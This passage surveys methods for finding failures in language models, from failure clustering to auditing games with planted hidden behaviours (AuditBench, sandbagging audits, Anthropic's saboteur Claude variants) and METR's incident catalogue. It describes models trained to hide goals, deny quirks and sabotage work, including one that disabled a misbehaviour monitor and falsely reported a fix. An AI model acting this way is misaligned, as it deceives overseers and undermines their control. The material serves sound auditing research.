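
For each new question, the question-writing model uses its tools to work out a reference answer, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the target model's reply matches it. Huang and colleagues allow only questions with definite answers, which makes the judge's task much easier. In a sample, the judge agreed with five human annotators every time. The annotators accepted 93.6% of the reference answers as correct.

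The remaining 6% matter more for stronger models. As the target, GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of the questions. If 6% of the questions had wrong reference answers and GPT-5.2 had answered them correctly, they would make up about a fifth of its recorded failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on about 80%, they would make up less than a tenth.

#### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM has a language model describe what went wrong in each failure, then embeds that description together with the question so that failures aren't grouped by subject alone. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

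To name a group, a language model reads a few typical failures and some from the group's edge. Each failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly, which is meant to show where the failures stop. Johnson and colleagues recommended showing people this kind of counterexample.

Huang and colleagues compared the groups with those they obtained from failures on fixed benchmarks. Multiplying the number of groups by their average size also gives the number of failures they contain:

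| Target model | Benchmark groups | Failures in them | ProbeLLM groups | Failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

ProbeLLM's failures formed 2.5 to 5.5 times as many groups, even though three of the four models had slightly or considerably fewer failures to group. This suggests its failures were more varied. But ProbeLLM is designed to search for new subjects, so some of the extra groups may reflect new subjects rather than new ways of failing. For example, one of GPT-5.2's groups concerned a specialised topic in spectroscopy.

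The researchers also mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them together. Few groups contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds many weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but model-written questions may also differ from benchmark questions in style, which could place their failures in separate groups.

The groups were fairly stable across clustering settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group in at least one setting did so in 55% to 82% of all 25 on average, depending on the target model.

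None of these results measures the false discovery rate. Huang and colleagues report a "noise rate" of about a third to a half for ProbeLLM, which is the share of failures that the clustering left out. Annotators gave the group descriptions average scores of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but they compared each description only with the failures that had produced it. A stronger test would be to write new questions that fit a description and compare the model's failure rate on them with its failure rate on similar questions that don't fit. At less than $0.10 per question, this would be affordable.

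### Testing whether a failure mode causes the errors

Questions that a model gets wrong may share a property that did not cause the errors. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tests for causes by changing the questions. A language model compares the tested model's wrong reasoning with a reference solution, finds where they diverge and names a possible failure mode, such as overlooking a constraint. For each group of similar questions, *TRUE* selects five failure modes. It then edits questions that the tested model solved to introduce these modes, and edits questions that it failed to remove them, working out new correct answers where necessary.

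Five modes can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the effect of one mode may depend on which others are present. Yang therefore uses the Shapley value, which averages a mode's effect over every order in which the modes could be added. Suppose the error rate is 10% with neither of two modes, 40% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. A adds 30 points if added first and 40 if added second, so its Shapley value is 35 points. B adds 10 points if added first and 20 if added second, for a Shapley value of 15. The two values add up to the total increase of 50 points.

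"Area calculation" had the highest value (0.37) in a group of basic mathematics questions, and "overlooking constraints" had the highest (0.25) in a group of logic questions.

This is stronger evidence than finding that failures look alike, because it tests what happens when the suspected cause changes. But adding an area calculation to a question also makes it longer and adds a step. Yang did not add harmless material of similar length for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the extra length. Some modes, such as "logical consistency errors", also describe the mistake instead of the question, and it is unclear how they could be added to a question.

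Yang repeated the analysis on smaller samples to see whether it gave the same modes. The average overlap between runs was at least 0.59, where two lists of five modes that share four would score 0.67. The modes' order of importance was much less stable. The average correlation between the orders from different runs ranged from 0 to 0.71 across the six groups and four sample sizes, and was at most 0.44 with the largest samples. Yang did not estimate how many of the named modes were false.

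### Propose and verify

An auditor can also look for failure categories by having a language model compare the questions that the target got wrong with those it got right. In the propose-and-verify pattern, one model reads a few texts from each set and proposes ways the sets differ, and another checks the proposals against many more texts.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of using one model to propose descriptions of how two sets of texts differ and a second model to test them. The system showed GPT-3 five texts from each set at a time and collected 60 proposed descriptions. For each description, the second model judged which text fitted it better in 400 random pairs, each containing one text from each set. The system returned the five descriptions that best distinguished the sets.

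The researchers tested several versions on 54 pairs of sets for which people had already written descriptions:

| Version | Pairs with a description close to a human one |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no check | 4 (7%) |
| Smaller GPT-3 with the check | 17 (31%) |
| Smaller GPT-3 with the check and extra training | 33 (61%) |
| Largest GPT-3 with the check and extra training | 41 (76%) |

The check alone raised the result from 7% to 31%. But the second model drew its pairs from the same sets as the first, so the check was not fully independent. The benchmark also measures similarity to human descriptions, not the share of reported differences that are false. The system found that classifiers trained on a dataset of spam text messages treated every hyperlink as spam.

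#### Goals and held-out text

The 2023 system by Zhong and colleagues also takes a goal, such as "compare the side effects of two drugs". Raters judged 79% of its proposals directly relevant when it had a goal, compared with 52% when it didn't.

The researchers also tested the system on 300 artificial pairs of sets, each with one difference that mattered to the goal and a more obvious one that did not. An answer that named the obvious difference counted as wrong even though it was true. With GPT-4 proposing the hypotheses, the system named the right difference 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% without the check. A goal therefore makes the results more useful, but it steers the search towards what the user already thinks is important.

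Zhong and colleagues checked for false discoveries in only a small part of their results. Their system reported 3,296 differences on 675 real problems. It proposed and checked its hypotheses on half of each set of text, and the researchers held out the other half. They then chose 21 differences that seemed useful and likely to pass, and paid people to check them on the held-out half. Thirteen passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 10%. That target applies only to those 13, not to the thousands of differences that nobody checked on the held-out text.

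The differences were also smaller in the human check. For the five examples that the researchers describe in most detail, the average gap between the sets was 25 points when the model judged the text and 11 when people did. Some of this drop probably comes from using new text and some from replacing the model judge with people, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The system's list also contained repeats, such as separate entries for rude, unprofessional staff and for rude, unhelpful staff, so counting the entries would overstate how many distinct differences it found.

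#### Starting from features

In these systems, the proposals depend on which texts the first model reads. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 990 ordinary documents. A language model found the combinations in some runs but not others, depending on how the researchers had shuffled the documents. The researchers were able to recover the combinations using sparse autoencoder features.

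Movva, Peng and colleagues therefore reverse the order in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They first compute features for every text, then use regression to select the features that best predict an outcome, and finally ask a language model to describe the selected features. Their outcomes included clicks on headlines and restaurant ratings, but the outcome could also be whether a model's reply was a failure.

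A feature may predict failures while its description does not, because the two do not match perfectly. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the difference between the feature's gap in failure rate and the description's gap:

difference ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the described property

Here precision is how often the feature responds when the property is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the feature responds. Suppose the feature responds to 5% of texts and has a gap of 30 points, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 95%. The gaps for the feature and the described property then differ by at most about 11 points, so the property's gap is at least 19 points. With a precision of 60%, the limit on this difference would exceed 30 points, so the property might be unrelated to failure.

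On three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for each of three other methods. The method's remaining 15 hypotheses are unconfirmed but not necessarily false, because a test can miss a small real difference. The count therefore gives some evidence about how often the method reports false hypotheses, but it is not a false discovery rate.

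Later work extends this approach in two directions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while accounting for background conditions that the researcher names. This can matter if, for example, mentioning a doctor raises a model's failure rate by 20 percentage points in English and lowers it by 20 in French. With equal numbers of questions in each language, the overall difference would be zero.

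*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines features with statistical tests designed for very large numbers of hypotheses. Its features come from an autoencoder trained on other text, so they are fixed before anyone examines the new data, and the auditor knows how many hypotheses to correct for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

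#### Trees of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises questions by the skill they require. A language model names the skill behind each question without mentioning the question's specific content, which should make questions less likely to be grouped by subject. The method embeds these skill names and repeatedly divides them into smaller clusters, producing a tree with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

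EvalTree reports a skill as weak if the model's accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold, both on that skill and on each sufficiently large skill directly beneath it in the tree. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic operations, EvalTree searches further down the tree for the weak part instead of reporting "algebra".

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on simulated results for models with known weak skills. They report that it identified the weaknesses more precisely and completely than two other methods, including one based on the 2022 propose-and-verify system. They also measured real models' average accuracy on held-out questions that matched the skills reported as weak. This average can be low even if some of the reported weaknesses are false. EvalTree does not correct for the number of skills it tests, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due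 to chance.

#### Hypotheses tested on new prompts

Jiang and colleagues mostly checked proposed differences between models by having a judge look for each one in the same replies that had suggested it, and they did not measure a false discovery rate. In two cases, however, they tested a hypothesis on new prompts. One hypothesis was that newer OpenAI models, when playing a character, more often write about objects as if they were people. A judge's scores for replies to 185 new role-play prompts supported it.

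The other hypothesis came from 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an openly available model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the replies, because many replies to mathematics problems included the sentence "I hope it is correct." A language model that searched the same examples for correlations did not find this one.

The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied five properties, such as whether the question had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu 3 had learned to add the sentence when answering questions with several parts and a character, including some about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which did not have this training, never used it.

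## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Tulu 3 learned to add "I hope it is correct" from its training data, and nobody has a list of the other habits it learned there. Without such a list, researchers can't measure what an audit misses, so they plant a behaviour in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can identify it. This test, called an auditing game, is the counterpart of planting slices in image classifiers.

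### Human teams and the agents that followed

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model that it had trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means doing whatever scores well in training even where users would not want it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams detected the goal. Four teams are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if each team had only a 25% chance, three or more would succeed about 5% of the time. All four audited the same model, so the result covers only one hidden goal.

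People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, and few people have the expertise to take part. Anthropic therefore built three auditing agents and tested them on models with planted behaviours:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Name the hidden goal from the human teams' audit | Succeeded in 13% of single runs, and 42% of the time when many runs pooled their findings |
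| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes | In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Red-teaming agent | Find unspecified behaviours through hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which look for meaning in a model's internal numbers. In one run, these tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a follow-up check confirmed this. The investigator tended to fixate on an early idea in single runs, so Anthropic pooled runs. The improvement from 13% to 42% is no larger than a few extra attempts could bring, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Anthropic used this audit while developing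 the investigator, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a new hidden goal.

A researcher tells the evaluation agent which behaviour to test for, so its 88% does not measure how often it discovers behaviours. The red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10 is closer to such a measure, but the agent produced many transcripts that looked concerning, and a person had to review them to find the real behaviours. The figure does not reflect how many transcripts the person reviewed without finding one.

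Anthropic's *Petri* also searches broadly. It builds its conversations from short descriptions of situations, called seed instructions. For its release in October 2025, Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models, because a single hidden goal cannot show which tools work in general. It contains 56 modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, some models invent citations when the user asks for sources on AI safety, and others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally.

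The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 6,000 example conversations, of which 3,000 showed the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. When asked about it before any further training, the models taught with documents admitted the behaviour in about 51% of test answers, and those taught with conversations in about 9%. The researchers therefore trained all the models not to admit it, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the other half. Fourteen behaviours, two teaching methods and two kinds of concealment training give the 56 models.

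The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it reduced its findings to at most ten guesses. A judge then decided whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per model in each configuration, or 896 times per configuration. These are some of the results:

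| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User simulation, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text instead of answering in a chat. In user simulation, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the target's reply. In the automated versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them on the target and returns the results. Honesty steering shifts the target's internal activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

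User simulation worked well on the models that favour Anthropic researchers. When these models wrote a user's message, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies. With the automated tool, the agent named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another, but with chat alone it rarely did. In the terms used for image classifiers, the agent used the tool to find the slice, users from Anthropic, and then used ordinary questions to show that the behaviour was concentrated there.

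Automated text completion was the best tool overall, succeeding in 58.0% of runs, mainly because it worked well on models taught with documents. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups taught this way. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that continuing plain text resembles the way these models learned. Since all four groups are the same size, the overall rate implies a success rate of about 31% on the models taught with conversations. On the hardest group, taught with conversations and given the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

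Petri's result also depends on the behaviours in the benchmark. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent recognised a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. The overall gap of 4.6 points is small next to these differences, and a different choice of 14 behaviours could have reversed it. Sheshadri and colleagues also used Petri's default seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A researcher who suspected flattery or political bias would write other seeds, so the 30.9% reflects the default seeds more than the tool itself.

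### Why useful tools did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by having a judge decide whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools regularly produced such evidence but did not improve the agent's success rate, and the researchers found three reasons for this.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The automated version reliably revealed certain behaviours in the models taught with documents, but agents with the plain version named those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, the agent often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Automation helped because the agent no longer had to think of many good inputs itself.

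Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its effort on those faults. On the models taught with documents and given the weaker concealment training, Petri's summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

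Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and misread it. One model grows much more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another model writes programs that merely reproduce the expected answers to a set of tests. An interpretability tool listed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this specific behaviour.

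In some of these cases the agent tested an early hypothesis and neglected others, much like the models and people in studies of confirmation bias. A search can therefore fail at interpretation even when the earlier grouping or prompting worked. This happened when people described the groups found by Domino and PlaneSpot, and testing a tool without its user would not reveal this kind of failure.

### What ten guesses measure

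AuditBench's success rates do not count wrong guesses. With automated text completion, the success rate was 58%. If every run submitted ten guesses and each successful run contained one match, 94% of all the guesses would have been wrong. The real share could be lower, because the agent could submit fewer than ten.

Generous scoring also rewards guesses made without evidence. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could submit the same ten every time without questioning the target and succeed on 71% of the models. The agent in the study did not have the list, and the judge had instructions to reject vague descriptions. Still, a guess such as "flatters users" is plausible for almost any chatbot and would count as a success on the models that flatter. Researchers could estimate how much this matters by scoring each run's guesses against the 13 behaviours the target does not have.

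The agent's instructions stated that the target definitely had a planted behaviour, so the agent had no reason to conclude that a model was clean. It had instructions to keep searching even if it was certain it had found the answer, and to finish with close to the maximum number of guesses if the evidence supported that many. This makes sense when missing the behaviour means failing the audit and wrong guesses are not penalised. The agent also had to provide good evidence, including similar situations that did not trigger the suspected behaviour.

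All 56 target models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates cannot show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model with no planted behaviour. A guess counted as a miss could also be correct, because it could describe a quirk that Llama 3.3 70B already had and the researchers did not remove.

Sheshadri and colleagues also introduced a fault by accident. In an earlier version of the benchmark, some models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. The team discovered this when they had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked for it, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training, and they traced it to a mistake in the data for that training. After they corrected the data and retrained the affected models, the worst model's rate on questions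 chosen to bring out the fault fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%. They then repeated the experiments. In the earlier version, an agent that correctly reported this fault would have been marked wrong because the fault was not in the answer key.

The same scan flagged other behaviours, but when the researchers sampled about 17,000 new replies, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of them. An investigator that sees one strange reply may therefore report something that the model almost never does.

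### Audits that include harmless models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives a clearer picture of false alarms. Some AI companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer can misuse this to weaken the model's safeguards. The study tested an agent that had to decide whether this had happened. The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, each 20 times with every set of tools. It could compare the model before and after the customer's training and, with most sets of tools, read the training data. It gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

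With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. A cut-off strict enough to avoid all false alarms would have lowered detection to 6.2%. The test included only 100 audits of harmless cases, so the difference between these detection rates depends on very few audits. The audits also covered only five models, and repeated audits of one model are not independent evidence about others.

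Pooling audits also helped here. With access only to the training data and the two models, a single agent detected 5.6% of harmful cases without any false alarms. An agent that first reviewed the reports of ten separate audits detected 49.4%. The pooled audits in this test had to avoid flagging harmless models, unlike those in Anthropic's earlier test, so the gain cannot come simply from raising more alarms.

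Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most alarms can be false if real problems are rare. Suppose a company audits 10,000 customer models, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates above, the agent would catch about 6 of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. If half of the models were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be false.

Truly harmless control models can be hard to find. The agent often gave high risk scores to models meant to be harmless, sometimes with good reason. One of them, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Researchers therefore need to check their control models as carefully as the models with planted behaviours.

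An auditing game can require auditors to avoid false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared a mix of ordinary models and models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on a test. A second team had to tell them apart. To win clearly, the second team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every ordinary one, and support each accusation with understandable evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues report that studying the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones.

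### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a similar test on versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. The test also included two benign models. The first had knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems, and the researchers made all the other models from it. The second had extra training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

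The researchers first ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's pre-release audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each saboteur and under 50% for each benign model.

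In one of the incriminating transcripts, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for signs of misbehaviour. The model stopped the crashes by making the program search for nothing, then reported that it had fixed the problem. The benign models also raised some suspicion. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear examples.

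The agent's summary report and average scores alone would have exposed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The judge had almost always flagged sabotage in those two models' transcripts, but the tool's summary of thousands of conversations left this out. The saboteurs' averages also looked ordinary because all five models misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. An average over all conversations can hide a concentrated failure, just as overall accuracy can for a classifier.

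The choice of comparison also mattered, because the average scores of both the saboteurs and the benign models would have stood out immediately against the released model's. An auditor without suitable controls could have reported all five as saboteurs.

Perfect results on five models, three saboteurs and two benign, are consistent with a wide range of error rates. An audit that detects each saboteur with probability p catches all three with probability p³, which is below 5% only if p is below about 37%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the detection rate is above about 37%. An audit with a false alarm rate of q clears both benign models with probability (1 − q)², which is below 5% only if q is above about 78%, so the false alarm rate could be as high as about 78%. Showing that it is below 5% would require clearing 59 benign models in a row.

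These bounds also assume that the models are independent examples of the ones an auditor would meet in practice. But the models share a starting point, and the researchers trained all three saboteurs in similar ways, so the bounds cannot be used to predict how well the audit would work on a saboteur with a different origin.

### Asking models to report on themselves

Another approach is to make the model describe its own hidden behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compares two methods that do this by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, to the model. The older method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new models. SAR, which the paper introduces, trains a separate adapter for each model under audit, using the data from which that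 model learned its behaviour.

They tested both on eight versions of the openly available model Qwen3-14B. Seven had a planted behaviour, such as switching to French when a rare marker appears in the prompt. The eighth was a control trained only on ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers asked each model 100 general questions about unusual behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the target behaviour. For the control, the target was a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. Averaged over all eight models, SAR succeeded on 66% of questions and the older method on 39%. Like AuditBench's ten guesses, this rule is generous, because a method whose answers are right only 20% of the time would succeed on 67% of questions if the five answers were independent.

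Unlike AuditBench, the study also counted wrong answers. A judge separated vague but harmless replies, such as "my knowledge has a cutoff date", from confident descriptions of a behaviour the model did not have. These confident errors made up 59% of all answers with the older method and 29% with SAR. On two of the planted behaviours, at least 99% of the older method's answers were confident errors, so asking again would not have helped. Most of the older method's unsuccessful answers on the control also described invented behaviours.

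These rates are shares of all answers, including those that make no specific claim, so they are not false discovery rates. They also depend on an unreliable judge. Four people and two AI models re-examined a sample of the answers. Their corrected estimates were 59% for the older method and 35% for SAR, or 51% and 40% using only the three volunteers' ratings. SAR still made fewer confident errors in every version, but its advantage was smaller than in the judge's figures.

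An answer could also count as correct if it named the wrong trigger. For example, a model might accurately report that it switches to French but wrongly claim that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. Both methods often invented such conditions, and the scoring ignored them. An auditor looking for a failure category needs to know the condition as well as the behaviour, because the condition determines which inputs to test and which users will be affected.

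A newer method does not require knowing the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how briefly training a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out its hidden behaviour, even when the examples do not closely match that behaviour. The method worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

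### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Planted behaviours are likely to be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that develops over a long training process may be more diffuse. The training method can also leave clues. When Treutlein and colleagues had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. They suspect that such confessions may occur only because of how they trained the model, and they would not expect to be able to rely on them with a more realistic saboteur.

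A well-concealed planted behaviour may also be harder to find than a natural one. AuditBench trained its models to hide their behaviour, whereas nobody trained Tulu 3 to hide its hopeful sentence. Many natural behaviours have simply gone unnoticed, and an auditor may find them by asking about them or reading enough replies.

Small changes in training can affect an audit's success more than the behaviour itself does. Kutsyk and Zieliński planted one behaviour, adding French phrases to English replies, with two different training settings. The older self-report method succeeded on 100% of questions with one setting and 10% with the other. On AuditBench, average success across all tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers taught and concealed the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which of these settings best resembles the training of future models, so Sheshadri and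 colleagues recommend testing each tool on several.

Some behaviours fall between planted and natural. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models was trained only to answer numbers with the names of former German cities, but it also began to bring up German nationalism in unrelated conversations. Three of their seven behaviours spread beyond the training examples in this way. After the raters' corrections, SAR named these wider behaviours in an average of 63% of its answers and the four directly trained behaviours in 28%. For the older method, the figures were 14% and 45%. The samples are small, and the wider behaviours' broader descriptions are easier to match, but the reversal suggests that no single adjustment could convert success on planted behaviours into success on natural ones.

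Failures on planted behaviours may be more informative than successes. An audit that misses a saboteur making no attempt to hide would probably miss a careful one too, but catching it is only a basic test. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage to be much harder to detect if every harmful action could pass for an honest mistake. No single transcript would then be incriminating, and an auditor might have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. They have not seen their current agents do this effectively.

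## Failures found in real systems, where the full list is unknown

Treutlein and colleagues could score their audit because they had trained the saboteurs themselves. When researchers study a released model or the records of its work, nobody has a full list of the failures, so the researchers cannot calculate what share they found. Their counts also depend on who was looking and what they chose to write down. However, they may find failures that nobody would have thought to plant, in situations that real users create.

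METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that shows how much a list of failures depends on its sources. It lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. The two companies may publish different amounts, so these counts can't be used to compare how often their models misbehave. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. METR picked the most interesting ones after a quick review.

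None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

### Failure reports and Deblinder

Users may encounter failures that a developer's test data does not contain. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, proposed collecting users' short descriptions of how or why a model went wrong. A single report is weak evidence because it covers one error and the user can only guess at the cause. The researchers therefore built Deblinder, a tool for finding patterns across many reports and testing whether those patterns hold.

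The researchers imagine an airport where a model checks that travellers have taken off their glasses for a photograph, and travellers can report its mistakes at the kiosk. Their study used reports from paid crowdworkers instead of users of a working system. They trained an eyeglass detector to over 99% accuracy on photographs of celebrities, then collected 163 reports by paying workers a dollar each to look at three photographs the detector had got wrong and explain why. For an image-captioning model, they collected another 55 reports on how the captions were wrong, since a caption can be wrong in many ways. The workers saw only errors that the researchers already knew about, so they could suggest explanations but could not find new errors.

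Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places them on a map, with similar phrases close together and common ones in larger type. For example, "frames" is near "rims", and "hat" is near "helmet". The developer reads the reports that contain a phrase and groups by hand those that seem to describe the same problem.

Suppose the developer suspects that the detector misses glasses with clear frames. With Deblinder, the developer can search the photo-sharing site Flickr for new pictures of people in clear frames and count how many the detector gets right. The reports cover only errors, so the detector may still be right about most people with clear frames. The developer can also darken the frames in a photograph and see whether the output changes. This helps separate the effect of clear frames from that of other features the reported photographs might share, such as glasses worn low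 on the face.

Ten AI practitioners tried the tool in sessions of up to an hour. The researchers merged their hypotheses into eight:

| Suspected weakness | Practitioners who named it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Hidden eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
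| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

Cabrera and colleagues do not report how many of the eight were confirmed when checked. They take the overlap between practitioners as a sign that Deblinder reveals the most common patterns in the reports. The overlap is not independent evidence that the detector has these weaknesses, because all ten practitioners read the same reports. One practitioner did not realise at first that the reports covered only misclassified photographs.

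A retraining experiment indirectly supports the most common hypotheses. The researchers added 673 photographs to the training data, mostly of people with clear glasses or partly covered faces. For comparison, they trained another version with 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The first version did better at almost every size of training set, although the benefit shrank as the original training data grew. Since the researchers added the clear-glasses and covered-face photographs together, the result does not confirm either weakness separately. The experiment also did not test the rarer hypotheses.

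### What users notice and report

The number of reports about a problem depends on how likely the people affected are to report it. Suppose the airport's comment box is in English. The detector fails for 5% of 2,000 travellers who read English well and for 10% of 1,000 who do not, which is 100 failures in each group. If 30% of the first group's failures lead to a report, but only 10% of the second's do, the developer receives 30 reports from the first group and 10 from the second. The first group then appears to have three times as many problems, even though its failure rate is half as high. To compare the groups fairly, the developer would have to check a random sample of photographs from each.

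People's backgrounds also affect what they count as a failure, as Ribeiro and Lundberg found when people with different political views tested a toxicity filter.

A single user also has little to compare an error with. A woman misclassified by a gender classifier cannot tell from her own case that it is almost always right about lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru found this difference by testing both groups. Unless users compare experiences, they can more easily notice a bad output than a concentration of bad outputs in one group.

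The practitioners who tried Deblinder worked with many kinds of data, and their interviews suggested that failure reports work only when the people reporting understand the model's input and output. Most people can see that a caption describes the wrong animal, but few could recognise a model's mistake on financial data or an X-ray. Cabrera and colleagues suggest asking experts such as radiologists in those cases.

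### Gram: a released model family in simulation

Developers can also look for natural failures by simulating the work people give to a released model. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) did this with Google DeepMind's Gemini models. It builds on Petri and focuses on sabotage by agents that write code or do research, using 17 simulated deployments that each gave the model some incentive to sabotage its work. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and in as much as 8% when the auditor model tried to provoke misbehaviour.

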